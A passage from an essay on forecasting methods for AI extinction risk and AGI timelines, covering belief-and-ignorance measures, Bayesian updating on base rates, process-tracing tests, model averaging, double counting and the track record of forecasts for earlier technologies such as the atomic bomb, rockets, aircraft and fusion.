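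Lohn writes such a judgement as three numbers that add up to one: the evidence in favour, the evidence against, and ignorance. The probability is the evidence in favour divided by the total evidence for and against. He then considers a study where a group concerned about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Nobody asked either group to separate ignorance from evidence, but the bottom two rows of this table show one way they could have reached their answers.

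| | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A star on the die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

Although their probabilities differ 250-fold, the two groups in the table see equally strong evidence that AI will cause extinction. They disagree about how much evidence there is that it won't. Knowing this would help a policymaker, because the groups could then stop arguing about extinction scenarios and examine the evidence against extinction.

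The method also exposes an ambiguity in how people combine experts' judgements. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%, higher than either expert's. If they represent confidence that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules one uses. An analyst who has only the experts' two percentages can't tell which interpretation is right, even though the results differ about tenfold.

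The conversion to probability is the weakest part. Someone with 1% evidence for catastrophe, none against and 99% ignorance would get a probability of 1/(1 + 0), or 100%. The formula leaves out ignorance, so it is least reliable when people know least, which is when it is meant to be used. A policymaker who receives a Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of 99.85% also has little to base a decision on. Lohn concedes that the method still tries "to quantify the unknowable", that its rules can produce paradoxes, and that experts have had less practice with it than with probabilities. His practical advice doesn't use the formulas. He suggests that policymakers keep asking how likely a risk is, and also ask how strong the evidence is for it and against it.

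### In defence of the numbers

Defenders of probabilities reply that policymakers can't avoid estimating these risks, and that people who refuse to give a number just estimate them more vaguely. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile "even if the risk is negligible", and a reader can't tell whether "negligible" means one in a thousand or one in a billion.

People who give probabilities also commit themselves to other claims, which can be checked sooner. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack cut off electricity across the United States for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance and the second 80%. If it happens, the first person's estimate of extinction could rise to as much as one in 10,000. The second's could rise only to 12.5%, because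 the second person already expected such an attack.

Changes in a forecast can be informative even when the event seems unique. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, after weeks of confident predictions by commentators that it wouldn't.

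This is a good argument for giving numbers, but its example suits the argument better than extinction would. Forecasters could follow Russian troop movements week by week, and they found out within months whether they had been right. A rising estimate of extinction risk may show only that people have become more worried. The cyberattack is a better model because people can compare their forecasts with an event they will live to see.

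### Extinction and the arrival of capabilities

The critics' arguments apply much less to forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider forecasts of AI milestones achievable and meaningful, because such events are neither unique nor rare, and because predicting several of them well is some evidence that a forecaster can predict the next.

The choice of reference class also matters less for AGI than for extinction. Davidson's estimates for AGI by 2036, based on four classes, ranged from 1.5% to 9%, a sixfold difference compared with 1,700-fold for extinction. This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because small probabilities leave more room for large ratios, but a planner would still find Davidson's range easier to use.

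Evidence about capabilities also arrives gradually. An AI that can do a week's work is a step towards one that can do a month's, whereas extinction has no comparable partial stages. When METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, forecasters disagreed about how far to revise their dates, but those who revised them moved in the same direction. Their frameworks did not make them diverge, which the essay on non-canonical probabilities suggests could happen. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree widely about whether AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and both will know the answer in a little over two years.

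A second comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes another difficulty with forecasting extinction. The risk from an asteroid has a natural baseline, which is what will happen if nobody acts. The risk from AI has no such baseline, because people create it, and companies try to make their systems controllable just to sell them. The probability of extinction from AI therefore depends on what governments and companies will do, including how they respond to the estimate. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have a milder form of this problem, since a government could slow development.

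Forecasters make milestones easier to predict partly by defining them narrowly. In 2024, more than 1,300 people on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the result meant little for policy, because an AI's exam results don't even show whether it can replace workers. Forecasters can't define transformative AI this narrowly, because they want to predict its effect on society.

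## The case for combining base rates with causal evidence

A forecaster can use both base rates and causal evidence to estimate the probability of AGI. Kahneman, Tetlock and Davidson all recommend starting from the base rate and then adjusting it. For AGI, the forecaster takes the starting odds from the record of other cases and adjusts them using what they know about the causes of AI progress.

Under Bayes' rule, the forecaster adjusts the starting odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Davidson's central estimate of 8% amounts to odds of 8 to 92. Suppose the ratio is 20, meaning that AI's progress since 2021 is 20 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. The odds become 160 to 92, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 160/252, or 63%. The table gives the results for Davidson's low and high estimates, and for weaker and stronger evidence.

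| Starting probability | Likelihood ratio of 5 | Likelihood ratio of 20 | Likelihood ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 8% | 30% | 63% | 90% |
| 18% | 52% | 81% | 96% |

Even strong evidence doesn't make the starting point irrelevant. Three people who agree on a likelihood ratio of 20 can still end up at 17%, 63% and 81% because they began with different probabilities. The choice of ratio matters about as much, since someone who starts at 8% could finish anywhere from 30% to 90% depending on the ratio they choose.

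The 63% estimate is too high for a forecast made now, because it starts from Davidson's 8% probability of AGI over 16 years, and nearly six of those years have passed without AGI. His probability fell to 4.6% when he assumed that AGI would not arrive before 2025. Applying the same likelihood ratio of 20 to 4.6% gives 49%.

Some forecasts already imply a likelihood ratio of roughly 20. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 the Metaculus community gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Moving from 4.6% to 50% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 21, and starting from 1% would require a ratio of 99. The comparison is rough because Metaculus uses its own four-part definition of AGI.

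### Where a number like 20 comes from

A likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses, and forecasters can easily overlook the second. Recent progress may be just what one would expect if AGI were ten years away, but the ratio also depends on how likely such impressive progress would be if AGI were still fifty years away. If the two probabilities are 60% and 3%, the ratio is 20. If the second is really 12%, the ratio is 5, and a forecaster who started at 8% for the ten-year hypothesis should move only to about 30%.

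Past cases help somewhat in estimating the second probability. Garfinkel collected conflicting claims about insect-level AI, which show that AI can seem on course for human-level ability when that is decades away. Base rates therefore inform both the starting odds and the estimate of how often a field that looks this promising disappoints.

Evidence from past economic growth is mixed. Davidson mentions that American income per head has grown at a very steady rate for 150 years, which is a reason to doubt that any technology will soon speed it up. But he also mentions models of world output over much longer periods, several of which predict much faster growth this century. A forecaster has to decide how much to trust each, because Bayes' rule doesn't determine this.

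### Hoops and smoking guns

Political scientists have a similar problem when they try to explain a single revolution or war. Their main method is *process tracing*, which tests an explanation against detailed evidence from inside the case. Stephen Van Evera named its two main tests, and others, including Andrew Bennett and David Collier, developed them. Mahoney (2012) works out the reasoning behind each test in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*.

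A *hoop test* looks for something that must be present if the hypothesis is true. Theda Skocpol, who compared the great revolutions, argued that peasants need some land of their own and some freedom from landlords to form strong village communities. Prussian peasants east of the Elbe had tiny plots and worked under their landlords' close supervision, so the hypothesis that they had strong communities fails. Passing a hoop test usually proves little, but it is more informative when few cases pass. For example, if women in the Indian state of Kerala have high status, they should live fairly long and be able to read. Both are true, and because that was unusual in India, it is real evidence of high status.

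A *smoking-gun test* looks for evidence that would exist only if the hypothesis were true. Passing it confirms the hypothesis, but failing it often does little to weaken the hypothesis, since most murderers are not caught holding the gun. One of Mahoney's examples is Barrington Moore's argument that England became a democracy only because landowners had enclosed the common land. Enclosure destroyed the traditional peasantry, and Moore held that no country in that era became democratic while it still had a traditional peasantry.

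Both tests apply a general rule to a particular fact. Skocpol's rule about land and freedom is almost a truism, which Mahoney considers an advantage because hardly anyone would dispute it. Moore's rule comes from comparing England with a few countries such as Germany, Japan, Russia, China and India. If Moore's rule has exceptions, enclosure is no longer a smoking gun. Mahoney calls a test based on an unreliable rule a *straw in the wind*, meaning that it shifts the odds but doesn't settle the question.

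On this account, both sides of the old argument about history are partly right. Process tracers can identify the cause of one event without a law that covers the whole event, as Scriven maintained, but they need general knowledge to do it. Mahoney notes that the strongest tests are deductions from lawlike premises, much like Hempel's explanations. But he disagrees with Hempel about what counts as an explanation. A barometer reading may let someone deduce that a storm is coming, but to explain the storm they need the mechanism that produced it.

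### Did AI speed up AI research?

The same tests apply to the claim that AI made research at Anthropic go 1.7 times as fast, which Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report.

A hoop test can use the general rule that automating a task saves no more time than people used to spend on it. By that rule, a 1.7-fold speed-up requires AI to do at least 41% of the work. Kwa's estimate for January 2026 was between 25% and 50%, and the share had probably risen by the autumn, so the claim probably passes. Passing is weak support, because AI could do 41% of the work and a shortage of chips could still hold research back. Under Kwa's assumption about how much research depends on computing power, AI would have to do at least 78% of the work. That is a much stricter test, but the assumption is far easier to dispute than the rule about saving time.

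Smoking-gun evidence would have to come from something closer to an experiment. Suppose Anthropic's researchers lost access to Claude for two months while the company kept the same staff and chips, and progress fell back to its old pace. As a general rule, a research group rarely slows down sharply when nothing else about it has changed. Say, for illustration, that the chance of such a slowdown is 60% if the claim that Claude speeds up research is true, and 3% if it is false. For someone who began at even odds, seeing the slowdown would raise the probability of the claim to 95%. Seeing no slowdown would lower it only to 29%, because two months might be too short for the effect to show.

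The slowdown has a likelihood ratio of 20 for the claim about Anthropic, but a much lower one for AGI by 2036, because AI could be speeding up research today and still run into an obstacle later. Suppose the claim is true in 80% of futures with AGI by 2036 and in 30% of the others. The chance of seeing the slowdown is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.03, or 49%, if AGI arrives by 2036, and 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.03, or 20%, if it doesn't. The ratio is only 2.4, which would raise an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 to 17%. Process tracing can establish what is causing progress now, but forecasters still have to judge how much that matters for 2036.

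### An average of five models

Many forecasters skip likelihood ratios and take a weighted average of several forecasts. Epoch AI did this in January 2023 with its five models. Eight staff members judged how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and Epoch AI averaged their answers.

| Model | Average weight | Range among staff | Chance by 2050 | Weight × chance |
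|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.83 | 47% | 23.5% |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.50 | 11% | 3.1% |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.29 | 8% | 1.3% |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 0 to 0.07 | 25% | 0.8% |
| Insights | 0.03 | 0 to 0.15 | 8% | 0.2% |

The last column adds up to 29%. Epoch AI published 27% because it averaged smooth curves fitted to each model's figures. It also got 8% by 2030 and 54% by 2100, with a median of 2089.

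About four-fifths of the 29% comes from Cotra's model, so the result depends mostly on how much one trusts biological anchors. The same calculation gives 16% by 2050 with the weights of the staff member who trusted that model least, and 41% with the weights of the one who trusted it most.

Averaging a base rate with another forecast also gives a different result from updating the base rate on the evidence behind that forecast. Suppose someone starts at 50%, sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20, and reports 95%. Averaging that equally with a base rate of 8% gives 52%, whereas updating the base rate on the same evidence gives 63%. Averaging treats the 95% as a competing opinion, although much of it may reflect evidence that the base-rate forecaster hasn't yet considered.

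### Counting the same evidence twice

Both ways of combining base rates with causal evidence can count the same fact more than once. Davidson's 8% estimate already includes the growth in AI researchers and computing power, so anyone who raises it because companies are buying so many chips is counting the chips twice.

Davidson's figures give an idea of how much double counting can distort a forecast. Switching from calendar years to growth in computation raised his estimate from 4.2% to roughly 10%, before any comparison with the brain. That switch multiplied the odds by about 2.5. A forecaster who starts from the 10% and applies that factor again gets 22%. Davidson also suggested that readers who find Cotra's report convincing should move towards its estimates. But his 15% version already includes comparisons with the brain, so some of that adjustment would count the same evidence twice.

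Pieces of evidence can also overlap. If longer coding tasks, higher benchmark scores and better mathematics all resulted from companies doing more reinforcement learning, the second and third add little to the first. Three independent clues with a likelihood ratio of 2.7 each have a combined ratio of about 20, which would raise a forecast of 8% to 63%. In the extreme case, where the second and third clues add nothing, the ratio stays at 2.7 and the forecast should rise only to 19%.

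Epoch AI's averages have this problem too. It described the models, whose forecasts averaged 27% by 2050, as roughly "prior-forming". A second group of five forecasts, which came from people's overall judgement and averaged 57%, it called "posterior-forming". The rise from 27% to 57% may not be due only to new evidence, because the people in the second group could have used the models already. Cotra's personal forecast is one of the five.

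Defenders answer that double counting is a misuse of the method rather than a flaw in it. A forecaster can start from the calendar-year version, which leaves out chips and researchers, and then add chips and researchers as evidence. When clues overlap, the forecaster can judge how surprising each one is given those already counted. The order in which the clues are counted then makes no difference.

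People may not manage this in practice. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, reworked a study of taxes on economic elites by replacing its process-tracing tests with explicit probabilities. Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, concluded that current Bayesian process tracing "introduces more bias than it corrects for". A reply, *Understanding Bayesianism*, defended the method and tried to clarify how to weigh evidence and compare more than two hypotheses. If specialists disagree about the method even for events that have already happened, AI forecasters should not expect their own ratios to be accurate to within a factor of two or three. An error of that size would change the answer a great deal, as the table above shows.

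### Averaging bad models

In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo criticized people for combining the results of outside-view and inside-view methods using weights chosen by intuition. He wrote that this "is not Tetlock's advice", nor is it the lesson of the forecasting tournaments. Tetlock's forecasters adjust a base rate for particular reasons, which other people can dispute. A weight of 0.50 for biological anchors is harder to dispute because it combines everything someone thinks about the model into one number.

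*Model combination and adjustment* (Muehlhauser, 2013) gives the fullest defence of combining. Muehlhauser was partly responding to Yudkowsky's objection that people who rely on a single reference class get answers more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies, such as Hanson's range for how fast the economy will double after the next transition. He proposed using several classes, weighting them by relevance, and then adjusting the result for anything important they leave out. In his example, a visitor to San Francisco chooses a Thai restaurant based on online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food. The visitor then eats a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour, and changes the plan because the reviews did not cover that situation.

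Unlike the diner, who can learn from many meals whether reviews or friends are the better guide, AI forecasters can't learn from many arrivals of AGI whether to trust Cotra or Davidson. They could instead weight each method by how well it predicts nearer milestones, though a method that predicts those well may still be wrong about AGI.

Even with arbitrary weights, averaging two forecasts can be better than picking one at random. Suppose a forecaster has no idea whether to believe Cotra's 47% chance of AGI by 2050 or Davidson's 11%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, picking one at random has an expected penalty of 0.54 if AGI arrives by then and 0.12 if it doesn't. Their equal average, 29%, has lower penalties in both cases, 0.50 and 0.08. The average would still score worse than whichever forecast turned out to be closer, so it is a good choice only for someone who can't tell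 which that will be.

Averaging does not help if both models are wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI justified its average by treating each weight as the chance that one model's assumptions are right. The weights add up to 100%, which leaves no chance that all five models are wrong. If a forecaster gives that possibility 40%, the chance of AGI by 2050 could be anything from 17% to 57%, depending on how likely they think AGI by then would be if all five were wrong. According to a comment under *Model Combination and Adjustment*, Monteith and colleagues found that a standard way of averaging models in machine learning does poorly because it too assumes that exactly one model is correct. Assigning weights to mixtures of models worked better in their tests, but they had data for comparing the mixtures, and AGI forecasters have very little.

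Muehlhauser also gives a real case in which knowledge of causes should have overruled a trend. The speed of a single processor had risen for decades through several changes of technology, so a forecaster using only that record would have expected it to keep rising. Engineers knew that smaller transistors would leak more current and overheat, and the rise stopped in about 2004. A researcher who later read the chip industry's technology roadmaps reported in the comments that the industry had identified the leakage problem well in advance and had the timing about right. Yet even though the industry knew why the trend would end, its roadmaps published between 2001 and 2005 still listed much higher speeds for the years ahead, and it cut those figures sharply only in the 2007 edition. In the roadmaps, the industry described the figures as targets rather than predictions, which may excuse some of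 the optimism.

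## What worked for earlier technologies without precedent

Atomic bombs, spacecraft and aeroplanes had no precedent, but people forecast each of them before it existed. People were just as confident about many other technologies that never came.

Each approach to forecasting AI implies a different track record for forecasts of earlier technologies. If base rates are the best guide, most confident forecasts of revolutionary technologies should have failed or come true late, even those backed by detailed reasons. If reasoning about mechanisms is the best guide, people who understood the causes of a new technology should have foreseen it while others dismissed it based on experience. If extending trends is the best guide, forecasts should have done best where someone already had a series of measurements to extend, and sudden jumps away from such trends should be rare. A forecaster can be right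 that a technology is possible and wrong about when it will arrive or what it will do, so it makes sense to grade these separately.

### The chain reaction

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read about the speech in *The Times*. By his own account, he was waiting at a red light in Southampton Row when he worked out how someone might get power from atoms.

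Rutherford had a theory too, though people often tell this as a story about an expert who trusted experience over theory. At the time, physicists split nuclei by firing protons at them. A hit could release more energy than the proton carried, but nuclei repel protons and nearly all the protons missed, so Rutherford was right that the process used far more energy than it released. Szilard thought instead about neutrons, which nuclei do not repel and which James Chadwick had discovered only the year before. If some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, one split nucleus would lead to two, then four, then eight. In a kilogram of uranium, about 81 doublings would split every atom.

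Szilard did not know which element would behave this way, and he did not find one in five years of searching. In December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, that it no longer needed to maintain the patent. That same month, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that neutrons were splitting uranium.

Even after the discovery of fission, Enrico Fermi, a leading authority on neutrons, thought a chain reaction was only a remote possibility. When Isidor Rabi asked how remote, Fermi said 10%, and Rabi replied that this was not remote if they might die of it. Fermi's estimate was reasonable, because nobody yet knew how many neutrons a uranium nucleus gives off when it splits. But physicists knew from Szilard's theory that they needed to measure this number, and by the spring of 1939 teams in New York and Paris had found that it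 was about two or more. Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942.

Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from the history of explosives. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

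Szilard's idea did not establish when a bomb would be built, however. That depended on whether a government would pay to produce enough uranium and plutonium, and Grace puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Niels Bohr argued in 1939 that making a bomb would mean turning the United States into a huge factory. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* similarly thinks people give physics too much credit for the bomb's sudden arrival and the scaling up of production too little.

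### Rockets in a vacuum

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the central equation of space flight in 1903, more than half a century before anything reached orbit:

*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

Here *v* is the speed a rocket gains, *u* is the speed of its exhaust, *m*₀ is its mass with fuel and *m*₁ its mass without. Leaving the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. With exhaust at 2.4 kilometres per second, close to the fastest the American physicist Robert Goddard had measured by 1919, the fuelled rocket must weigh about 106 times as much as the empty one. If the rocket burns hydrogen and oxygen, with exhaust at about 4.4 kilometres per second, the ratio falls to 13. These figures ignore air resistance and gravity during the climb, but they were enough to show that space flight was possible and that engineers should work on faster exhaust.

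Goddard suggested in a paper for the Smithsonian Institution that a rocket could carry flash powder to the Moon. An editorial in the *New York Times* on 13 January 1920 claimed that a rocket in a vacuum would have nothing to push against, and mocked him for lacking knowledge that high schools "ladled out daily". But a rocket pushes against its own exhaust, and Goddard had already confirmed this by firing rockets in a vacuum chamber. The newspaper printed a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon.

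Tsiolkovsky was much less successful with dates. In a recorded speech for May Day 1935, he said he had worked on rockets for forty years and had assumed trips to Mars would begin only after many hundreds of years. He now believed that many of his listeners would live to witness the first journey beyond the atmosphere. Yuri Gagarin made that journey 26 years later. Tsiolkovsky changed his mind because other people had started building rockets, not because the equation had changed since 1903.

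Rockets are also an example of a break in one trend that a forecaster could have foreseen by watching another. In 1945 the fastest aircraft that could carry a weapon across the Atlantic flew at 288 knots. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can't cover that distance unless it reaches roughly 7,000 knots. Grace points out that anyone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have worked out that the transatlantic speed record would leap as soon as a rocket had the range. It did in August 1957, when the Soviet R-7 flew at about 10,000 knots. Someone who had only extrapolated from past transatlantic speeds would have missed this.

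### Powered flight

The astronomer Simon Newcomb doubted in 1901 that anyone could build a useful flying machine with known materials and engines. His main argument was that a machine big enough to carry a person is much harder to lift than a bird, because doubling every dimension of a machine gives its wings four times the area but makes it eight times as heavy. The arithmetic is correct at any given speed, but lift increases with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can fly if it goes 41% faster.

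Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian, had better evidence than Newcomb, because his unpiloted steam-powered models had flown more than half a mile in 1896. The War Department gave him $50,000 to build one that could carry a man. His team largely scaled up the design of the models, and the full-size aircraft fell into the Potomac in October 1903 and again in December. Its frame was too weak for its size, the kind of problem Langley should have expected from Newcomb's argument.

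After the October crash, a *New York Times* editorial made something close to a base-rate forecast, about ten weeks before Orville and Wilbur Wright flew. It assumed that evolution needed a thousand years or more to produce a bird that flew easily, and estimated that mathematicians and mechanics might need one million to ten million years to produce a flying machine.

Davidson's formula can be used to estimate the chance of powered flight as of 1901. By then, researchers had failed for 102 years, counting from George Cayley's 1799 design for a fixed-wing aircraft. With Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success within two years was 2/(300 + 102 + 2 − 1), or 0.5%, and within fifty years it was 11%. A single success can't refute the 0.5%, because unlikely things sometimes happen. But the formula could not account for the most important fact about 1901, which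 was that the Wrights had begun to measure how wings actually performed.

The Wright brothers' glider in the summer of 1901 produced only about a third of the lift they expected. They had calculated lift as *kSV*²*C*, where *S* is the area of the wings, *V* is the speed, *C* depends on the wings' shape and angle, and *k* is a constant that engineers had been using since the eighteenth century. In the autumn they built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 miniature wings. They also concluded that *k* was about 0.0033 instead of the accepted 0.005, which by itself reduces the expected lift by a third. The next glider, built from their own figures, flew well.

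In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright recalled telling Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later, and Wilbur said he had distrusted himself and avoided predictions ever since. Hardly anyone knew more about the problem, but he misjudged the date because he based it on one bad summer of glider tests, before he had found the mistake in the lift equation. The brothers were also wrong about the effects of their invention. Orville wrote in 1917 that they had expected the aeroplane to make further wars practically impossible.

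### Fusion and molecular assemblers

Fusion power had a much better-established mechanism than the aeroplane did in 1901. Physicists knew that fusion powers the Sun, and the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. Researchers also knew that a reactor must keep a gas at tens of millions of degrees or more, dense enough and for long enough to release more energy than it loses.

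Early fusion researchers did not know how many ways the gas could escape. It was unstable, and solving one instability often exposed another. No power station runs on fusion yet. In December 2022 an American laboratory obtained 3.15 megajoules from a fuel pellet it had hit with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

Davidson's formula does better here. If serious research began in about 1951, the formula gives a 20/(300 + 4 + 20 − 1), or 6%, chance of success in the twenty years after 1955. Fusion researchers reply that their dates assumed governments would pay. A 1976 US government plan set out several levels of spending, the lowest of which would never lead to a working reactor. This is a fair defence of the physics, but a forecast of a date has to include a forecast of the funding. Szilard's idea also needed funding, which came through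 the Manhattan Project.

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, proposed in the 1980s that people would build "assemblers", machines that make almost anything molecule by molecule. His best argument was that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins to order. In 1995 he told *Wired* magazine that he expected the first assembler in 2015. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that the machine's "fingers" would be too fat to place single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Nobody has built such an assembler or proved it impossible. Biochemists did achieve the first step Drexler had suggested, designing new proteins, and David Baker shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024.

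Szilard and Drexler both used established science to argue that a machine nobody had seen could be built. Their cases differed mainly in how much remained unknown. Once uranium was known to split, Szilard's idea depended mostly on one number, which physicists measured within months. Drexler's route required a series of machines, each good enough to build the next, and no single measurement could show whether the whole series would work.

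### Eighty-two experts in 1964

Stories like these can support almost any conclusion, depending on who picks them. Studies that grade a whole list of forecasts are more reliable. The most famous of these lists came from the Delphi method, which Helmer and his colleagues devised to collect expert judgement. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people. Of the 82 who took part, roughly half were RAND staff or consultants. Gordon and Helmer divided the participants into six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart.

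For most developments, the study reports the median and quartiles of the years by which individual experts thought there was an even chance of success.

| Development | Median | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 | 1972–1988 | Broadly right, though nobody defined "reliable" |
| Fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | Not yet |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not yet |
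| A machine that answers printed IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Decades late |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not yet |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | About on time |

In *The Delphi Method*, Gordon (2016) listed 13 forecasts that had been on target, including oral contraceptives, organ transplants and automated translation. The big misses included fusion, weather control, general immunisation and a landing on Mars. Gordon called the review cursory, and it is a little generous. The science panel expected 20 breakthroughs by about 2000. Gordon counts 13 of these as successes and three as failures, and leaves out the other four. At least three of those four also failed, including the forecast that sea farms would produce a fifth of the world's food, so about two-thirds of the panel's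 forecasts were right at best.

The dates were worse. The science panel expected automated translators in the early 1970s, but good ones took at least another thirty years. On average, the date by which the experts were 90% sure a technology would arrive was 1.8 times as far away as the date by which they gave it even odds. At that ratio, they would have been 90% sure of fusion power by about 2004 and of the high-IQ machine by about 2011.

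The automation panel predicted what computers would do more accurately than how they would affect workers. It expected computers to take over enough office and service work to displace 25% of the workforce sometime between 1974 and 1979, and a third of the panel thought automation would bring social upheaval. Computers did spread through offices over the following decades, but they did not displace workers on that scale in the 1970s.

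The question about IQ tests also helps show whether discussion improved the forecasts. The middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025 in the third questionnaire and from 1984 to 2000 in the fourth. Language models that can handle such tests in plain English arrived in the 2020s, so the experts came to agree more closely on a range further from the right answer. The final version of the question also specified that the machine only had to give the answers, not understand them as a person does, which may explain some of the shift. But the range narrowed on most repeated questions, typically to about five-eighths of its original width. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Contributors to another Delphi study, from 1969, later reviewed their own forecasts, and Kreling reports in *Should we trust the oracle?* that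 these had been too optimistic.

Extending the current growth rate predicted the world's population in 2000 better than the panel did. Population was growing by about 2% a year in the early 1960s, and continuing that rate from 3.1 billion gives 6.4 billion in 2000. The panel expected growth to slow and forecast 5.1 billion, but the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The panel also expected 8 billion by 2100, and Bauman (2020) notes in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* that the world had nearly reached that number 80 years early. But the same 2% rate would produce more than 46 billion people by 2100, which no demographer expects. The panel correctly predicted that birth control would slow growth, but expected this to happen sooner than it did.

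### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel grade them. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight experts scored each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 of the 100 forecasts averaged 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The best included cheap worldwide communication and pervasive use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

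Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. It isn't entirely clear that they meant 90–95% would come true. Muehlhauser thinks they did, because they gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations and would have bet on some of those at odds of up to five to one. They must therefore have thought the items on the main list were more than 83% likely. If they gave every item 90% and 45% came true, their average Brier penalty was 0.45. Someone who knew nothing and gave every item 50% would have had a penalty of 0.25.

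Other graders get similar totals. Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, graded the list himself and found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in those years had come true or were on the way. Totals depend heavily on the grader, though. Hines reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% of his own predictions were exactly right, whereas the blogger Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

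Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. He attributes the difference to trends that were already visible in 1967, as computing and communication kept getting more capable and cheaper. He recommends looking for sustained trends of this kind.

This is good evidence for trend extrapolation, but forecasters in 1967 had plenty of trends to choose from. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that extrapolating from the progress of 1966 would have greatly overestimated later progress in materials, transport and drugs, and underestimated it only in electronics. The official aircraft speed record, for example, rose from about 1,132 to 2,193 miles per hour between 1956 and 1976, or about 53 a year. Another 24 years at that pace would have taken it to about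 3,470 by 2000, but the 1976 record still stands. Faster planes were possible, but few people wanted to pay for them. Falling costs are probably safer to extrapolate than record performance, because each fall brings in more customers, whose spending funds the next one.

### How often technologies jump

Even a reliable trend can break suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group later expanded, measured how often this has happened. It compares each new record with what the previous rate of progress would have produced. Suppose a technology at 600 units was improving by two units a year, then reached 800 five years later. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so it came 95 years early.

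The researchers examined 38 trends and found that 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events produced jumps of more than a century that stood out clearly from the earlier trend. They included the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons, with the last a jump of about 7,000 years. On average, a trend had about a 1% chance per decade of a jump this large and clear. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so they treat their rates as a rough upper limit. They found no ten-year jump in the ratings of chess programs or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a contest in 2012.

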